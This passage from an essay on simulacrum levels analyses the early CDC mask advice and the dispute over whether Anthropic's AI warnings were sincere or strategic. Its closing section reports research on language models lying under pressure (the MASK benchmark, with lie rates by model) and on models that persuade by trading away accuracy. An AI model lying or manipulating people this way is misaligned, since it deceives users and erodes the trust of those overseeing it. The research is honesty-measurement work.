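He was therefore open about wanting people to leave masks for hospitals. The dispute is over why he and other officials also said that masks wouldn't protect the public. Only to illustrate a way of analysing such events, a commenter under Zvi Mowshowitz's August 2020 post supposed that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) knew masks helped, didn't trust the public to conserve them, and gave out false information to protect the supply. The commenter told readers to treat this story as "utterly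 worthless" as an account of the actual response. Another commenter replied that the behaviour described put the agency at level 2 at least.

Some evidence suggests that at least one senior official believed the advice. On 5 February, Anthony Fauci, then director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, privately told a former health secretary that an ordinary drugstore mask would do little to keep out the virus, and advised her not to wear one on a trip. Misleading one traveller would have done little to protect hospitals' supply. In June, however, he told an interviewer that worry about the short supply of masks had prompted the early advice. Neither remark settles what Adams was thinking, and the readings of level 2 classify the advice differently depending on what he thought.

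| What Adams might have thought | Hoffman and Taylor | Mowshowitz | Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks don't protect the public, and people should know | Level 1 | Level 1 | Truthful |
| Masks don't protect the public, but I'd say so even if they did | Not a lie, so not level 2 | Level 2 | Bullshit |
| I don't know if masks protect the public, but hospitals need them | Not a lie by the traditional definition | Level 2 | Bullshit |
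| Masks protect the public, but hospitals need them more | Level 2 | Level 2 | Lie |

Kokotajlo's version would match Mowshowitz's in the last three rows if Adams said what he did mainly because of the hospitals' needs. If Adams believed masks worked, a Sage in his position could have asked people to leave them for nurses without saying whether they protected the public. A Pragmatist might have decided that this request wouldn't stop the buying and that a false statement would save lives.

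The later change of advice doesn't show which rule officials were following. On 3 April the CDC recommended cloth face coverings in public places where people couldn't easily keep their distance. It cited new evidence that people without symptoms were spreading the virus, which is a level 1 reason to change the advice. But it also asked the public to leave surgical masks and N95 respirators for health workers. People could make cloth coverings at home, so officials could now recommend covering the face without prompting people to buy the masks hospitals needed.

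## Charges of spin in debates about AI

People who argue about AI often accuse one another of saying things for effect, but they seldom mention simulacrum levels. Mowshowitz described the levels as an underrated idea in 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, an interview about AI, and discussed them in Clearer Thinking's *Simulacra levels, moral mazes, and low-hanging fruit* (2023), a podcast episode. But when he accuses people in AI of spin, he tends to use ordinary words like "lying" and "bad faith". His *AI #165* (2026), a long news roundup, contains several such accusations but never names the levels.

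The few explicit uses of simulacrum levels in these debates come mostly from LessWrong commenters. When Mowshowitz wrote that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wants to build chip factories in the United Arab Emirates, one commenter objected that people know only what Altman says he wants. The commenter couldn't tell which level Altman was speaking at, and suspected that Mowshowitz might not be at level 1 either.

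Another commenter checked the introduction to a plan for preventing human extinction from AI. The commenter placed its gist at levels 2 and 3, then marked each factual claim with a tick or a cross and judged about half of them accurate "on SL1". The claim that people can now create AI to rival humanity got a cross because its footnote led to an article about ChatGPT's score on an IQ test, though the commenter thought the claim was probably true. Somebody replied, correctly, that a claim can be at level 1 even if its references are poor. The ticks and crosses measured how well the claims were supported, so a sincere but careless author would get the same crosses as a cynical one.

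### The charge against Anthropic

The best-documented accusation of this kind, which doesn't use the levels, concerns a speech by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Clark published the speech in October 2025 in *Import AI 431*, an issue of his newsletter. In it, he called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and said he was "deeply afraid".

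David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). A company captures regulation when it gets the government to write rules that serve it, such as rules that only a large firm can easily follow. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups.

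Clark's warning makes sense at any of the four levels:

| Level | What the warning would mean | What would make Clark drop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | These systems are powerful and we don't fully understand them | Researchers learn to understand and predict them |
| 2 | You should be worried enough to support new rules | Worried people start supporting rules he doesn't want |
| 3 | I'm one of the people who take AI safety seriously | Those people stop worrying |
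| 4 | Being the worried AI company is a good position to hold | Reassuring people becomes more advantageous |

Sacks was accusing Anthropic of operating at level 2 for selfish reasons. Several people answered that Clark meant what he said, and Mowshowitz collected some of their replies in *AI #138 Part 2* (2025). A poster called Roon at OpenAI, a competitor, found Anthropic's sincerity obvious. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that nobody would publish something that sounds so strange to ordinary people without believing it. Albergotti, in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), drew on years of judging what companies say and concluded that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "aren't faking it".

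Clark's sincerity answers the charge if level 2 means lying, but not on Mowshowitz's definition, under which sincere statements can also be level 2. Clark was open about wanting an effect. He proposed telling far more people about the worries, asking how they felt and working out a policy from what they said. But wanting an effect doesn't make a statement level 2, since anyone who shouts a warning about a lion wants one too. The charge depends on whether Clark would still give the warning if he thought the systems were safe, and his sincerity doesn't settle that.

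### What the evidence can separate

Sacks's charge is easier to check than Clark's motives, because Sacks specified the effect Anthropic supposedly wanted. If Anthropic wanted rules that would hurt startups, we would expect it to have supported such rules when it had the chance.

The main rule Anthropic had supported was SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) pointed out that the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $7 billion a year. According to Mowshowitz, Sacks had praised SB 53 the week before as a possible model for a national law.

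This is good evidence against the claim about startups. It doesn't rule out a milder kind of capture, since a company just above the threshold might find the law more burdensome than Anthropic does. Amodei also argued that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense. That argument rests on Anthropic's interests, so it would hold whether or not Anthropic believed its own warnings.

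Anthropic's record on an earlier California bill, SB 1047, doesn't clearly support either account. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic demanded changes that weakened the bill and even then didn't endorse it. Anthropic would have had little reason to do that if it was trying to frighten legislators into strict rules. But if it was deeply afraid, it might have supported the bill, unless it thought the bill was badly designed.

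Repeating a warning for years is weak evidence that the speaker believes it, because someone using it strategically would also keep repeating it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) lists warnings that Amodei has given since 2023, when he told Congress that AI could enable people to create bioweapons within two to three years. The fears are also older than the companies, but this too is weak evidence of sincerity. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the idea of a corporate PR stunt is "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades. That history shows that the companies didn't invent the fears for publicity, though they could still be using them that way. Krueger allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

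A change in how the audience responds would be more informative, and something like one had occurred by August 2026. The investor Gavin Baker, speaking on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, blamed Amodei for feeding the public's dislike of AI, which had contributed to opposition to data centres, and called on him to present AI more positively. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reported Amodei's answer that the dislike was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and that AI companies could end it only by delivering benefits such as cures for cancer.

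If Amodei had been warning people only because it was good for business, Baker had given him a reason to stop. He didn't stop, which counts slightly in favour of level 1. The evidence is weak because the public's dislike might also have increased support for rules that Anthropic wanted, and the company was doing well. Kahn cited a Bloomberg report that its revenue had reached a pace of $65 billion a year. Baker's request was also odd, because he was asking Amodei to choose his message for its effect on the public, which Sacks was accusing him of already doing.

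Private records would be better evidence, as with Fauci's email about masks. Clark said in his speech that he had often phoned Amodei early in the morning or late at night to say he was worried that Amodei kept being right. Notes made at the time would show what the two men believed when they had no public to persuade. Clark's later account of the calls is weaker evidence because it was part of the speech whose sincerity is in dispute.

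Sacks thinks the warnings are meant to bring more regulation, but AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* accuses the industry of wanting less. It argues that talk of extinction drew policymakers away from "actual, proven risks" and helped the industry get less regulation. Its example is European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, who repeated the warning in September 2023, praised American companies' voluntary rules in the same speech, and months later pushed to water down much of the EU's AI Act. Different companies might want different things, but the two accounts show how easily a critic can infer a speaker's intent from what followed a statement.

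### Accusing the accusers

Mowshowitz wrote that he couldn't think of any way Sacks could fail to know that his charge was false, and he ruled out that Sacks was "merely 'bullshitting'". He thought Sacks was trying to make a bipartisan issue partisan so that Republicans would support having no rules for AI.

His evidence that the charge was false is much stronger than his evidence that Sacks knew it was false. People often believe false things about their opponents' motives. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after he had left the White House, as either a sincere critic or a determined strategist might. The accusation could also be at level 3, since attacking Anthropic is a way of showing which side one is on.

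One accusation in *AI #165* is that a Washington Post article misled readers with a true statement. The article, about content creators learning to spread warnings about AI, began with the words "On an AstroTurf lawn in Berkeley". "Astroturfing" means faking a grassroots movement, and Mowshowitz didn't believe the wording was a coincidence, though he agreed that the lawn was really made of AstroTurf. If he is right about the intention, the opening works like Mary's remark about Valentino's illness, and the reporter could defend every word of it. But the reporter may have just been describing the setting.

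### Do worried people shade their message?

People who worry about AI face similar charges, sometimes from one another. In a debate that Albergotti quotes, the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira agreed that Anthropic's employees are genuinely concerned, but thought the company was hypocritical. He argued that it benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can solve, because this makes continuing to build AI seem acceptable.

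A LessWrong commenter also saw a huge difference between saying there is a lot of risk and saying "please shut everyone down including me". If the leaders of AI companies would really prefer everybody to stop, the commenter thought, their failure to say so is conspicuous. Krueger offered a less suspicious explanation. He thinks the chief executives are scared of what they are close to building and would like something to defuse the race, but generally don't believe anything can. Their silence about a pause might then come from pessimism, although they could still say they would welcome one.

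The researcher Wei Dai argued that early AI safety advocates should have emphasised that humanity might need a long pause in AI development. Mowshowitz disagreed. He remembered the early advocates as quite willing to discuss extreme measures, and thought that their demands, which sounded crazy to outsiders, had helped turn people against them. Given another chance, he would try to convince people of other true things instead of putting more emphasis on a pause, and support for a pause might follow.

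This resembles the rule that Mowshowitz's Sage follows. He insists on true arguments, so he isn't indifferent to the truth, but he is choosing which truths to emphasise partly by how people will react. A listener would have to ask him directly how likely he thinks it is that a long pause will be necessary.

### The objection that nobody can check a motive

A LessWrong reviewer of the writing on simulacra objected to this whole way of analysing speech, complaining that analysts pick out quotations, describe how they depart from the literal truth, and "assert an imprecise and unverifiable reason" for them. The reviewer rarely found that this helped predict what the speakers or their institutions would do next. In the reviewer's view, people under pressure say whatever seems sensible at the time, as players in a very fast game of chess make moves that look good for a second. The reviewer doubted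 that anyone learns much from asking why a bad move was tempting.

Raymond Arnold replied that the reviewer had a point, because nobody had yet made a clear case that the levels explain much. But he thought this didn't mean there was nothing to explain. He argued that if people keep running into the same kinds of nonsense, knowing what produces it should help them predict it and avoid being taken in. The reviewer answered that rigorous analysis would need hard-to-get information about individual psychology and particular institutions, and asked for more attempts to falsify the model or make predictions with it.

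The dispute over Anthropic mostly supports the reviewer. After months of argument, outsiders still couldn't show whether Clark would have given his warning without believing it. But Sacks's charge implied that Anthropic would support rules that burden startups, and SB 53 is evidence against that. An accusation of level 2 can therefore be partly tested when the accuser says what the speaker wants people to believe and what the speaker hopes they will do as a result.

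Mowshowitz's criticism of Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, can be tested in a similar way. Huang said that stories about AI destroying jobs were false and "not going to help America". Mowshowitz thinks Huang was asking whether the stories were good for Nvidia. If so, Huang should say something different when a different message suits him. Mowshowitz reports that Huang had earlier said AI would take a lot of jobs and had told students not to study computer science. That fits the prediction, but Huang may have changed his mind. He said Nvidia's software engineers were busier than ever now that they had AI agents, which would be a level 1 reason for changing it.

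### Measuring lies in language models

Researchers can ask a language model the same question many times, with and without a reason to lie, which nobody can do with Clark or Sacks. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to separate honesty from accuracy. A model is accurate if its belief matches the facts, and honest if its statement matches its belief. The paper doesn't use the simulacrum levels, but its definition of lying is close to Hoffman and Taylor's level 2.

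The benchmark has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each concerns a fact that the researchers can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to make a false statement, for example in a press release or a grant proposal.
2. The researchers ask the model about the same fact three times without pressure. For yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief.
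3. Another language model works out which answer each response commits to, and a program compares the statement with the belief. A mismatch counts as a lie, while an evasive answer doesn't.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), a later paper that uses MASK, lists six forms of this pressure, including pressure to fabricate statistics, to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and to double down on a false statement the model has made.

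Among ten models that Ren and colleagues ranked, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures don't describe current ones. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet evaded the question or had no clear belief in at least 27%. Its low rate of lying came partly from keeping quiet, as a Sage would.

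More capable models were more accurate but not more honest. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. A test that checked only whether answers were true might therefore have rated the larger models as more honest. The measurements are somewhat rough, since the researchers' hand labels for 150 examples matched the automatic results 86.4% of the time.

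MASK gives much better evidence of a speaker's private belief than anyone can get in a political argument, but it doesn't establish the speaker's motive. Ren and colleagues chose situations in which a false statement would plausibly mislead somebody, but did not check separately whether the model intended to mislead. One of the few LessWrong posts to apply the levels to AI systems suggests why intent might matter. It proposes an additional level for a system that says whatever best achieves its goals, without distinguishing between changing people's beliefs and causing any other effect. Such a system could fail MASK without trying to make anybody believe anything.

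The benchmark also leaves out much of what Mowshowitz counts as level 2. It covers only explicit falsehoods, not deception by omission, so it wouldn't count a model that gave Mary's answer about Valentino as lying. Because MASK always pressures the model to make a false statement, it also can't identify a Trickster whose wishes happen to fit the facts. To find one, researchers would also have to test the model with the incentive reversed and see whether its statements followed its beliefs or the incentive.

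Research on persuasion comes closer to Mowshowitz's version, because it involves selecting messages for their effect on belief. Mowshowitz's *AI Companion Piece* (2025) quotes Kobi Hackenburg's results on how well language models change people's opinions. Models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with checkable claims, and each additional claim added about 0.3 percentage points of opinion change. But instructing a model to do this made it less accurate, and so did the most effective method of training models to persuade.

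Hackenburg's results suggest a limit to Mowshowitz's idea that the truth makes the best lie. They don't show whether the models were lying or bullshitting, because that depends on whether the models believed what they said. To find out, a persuasion experiment would have to elicit the models' beliefs separately, as MASK does.
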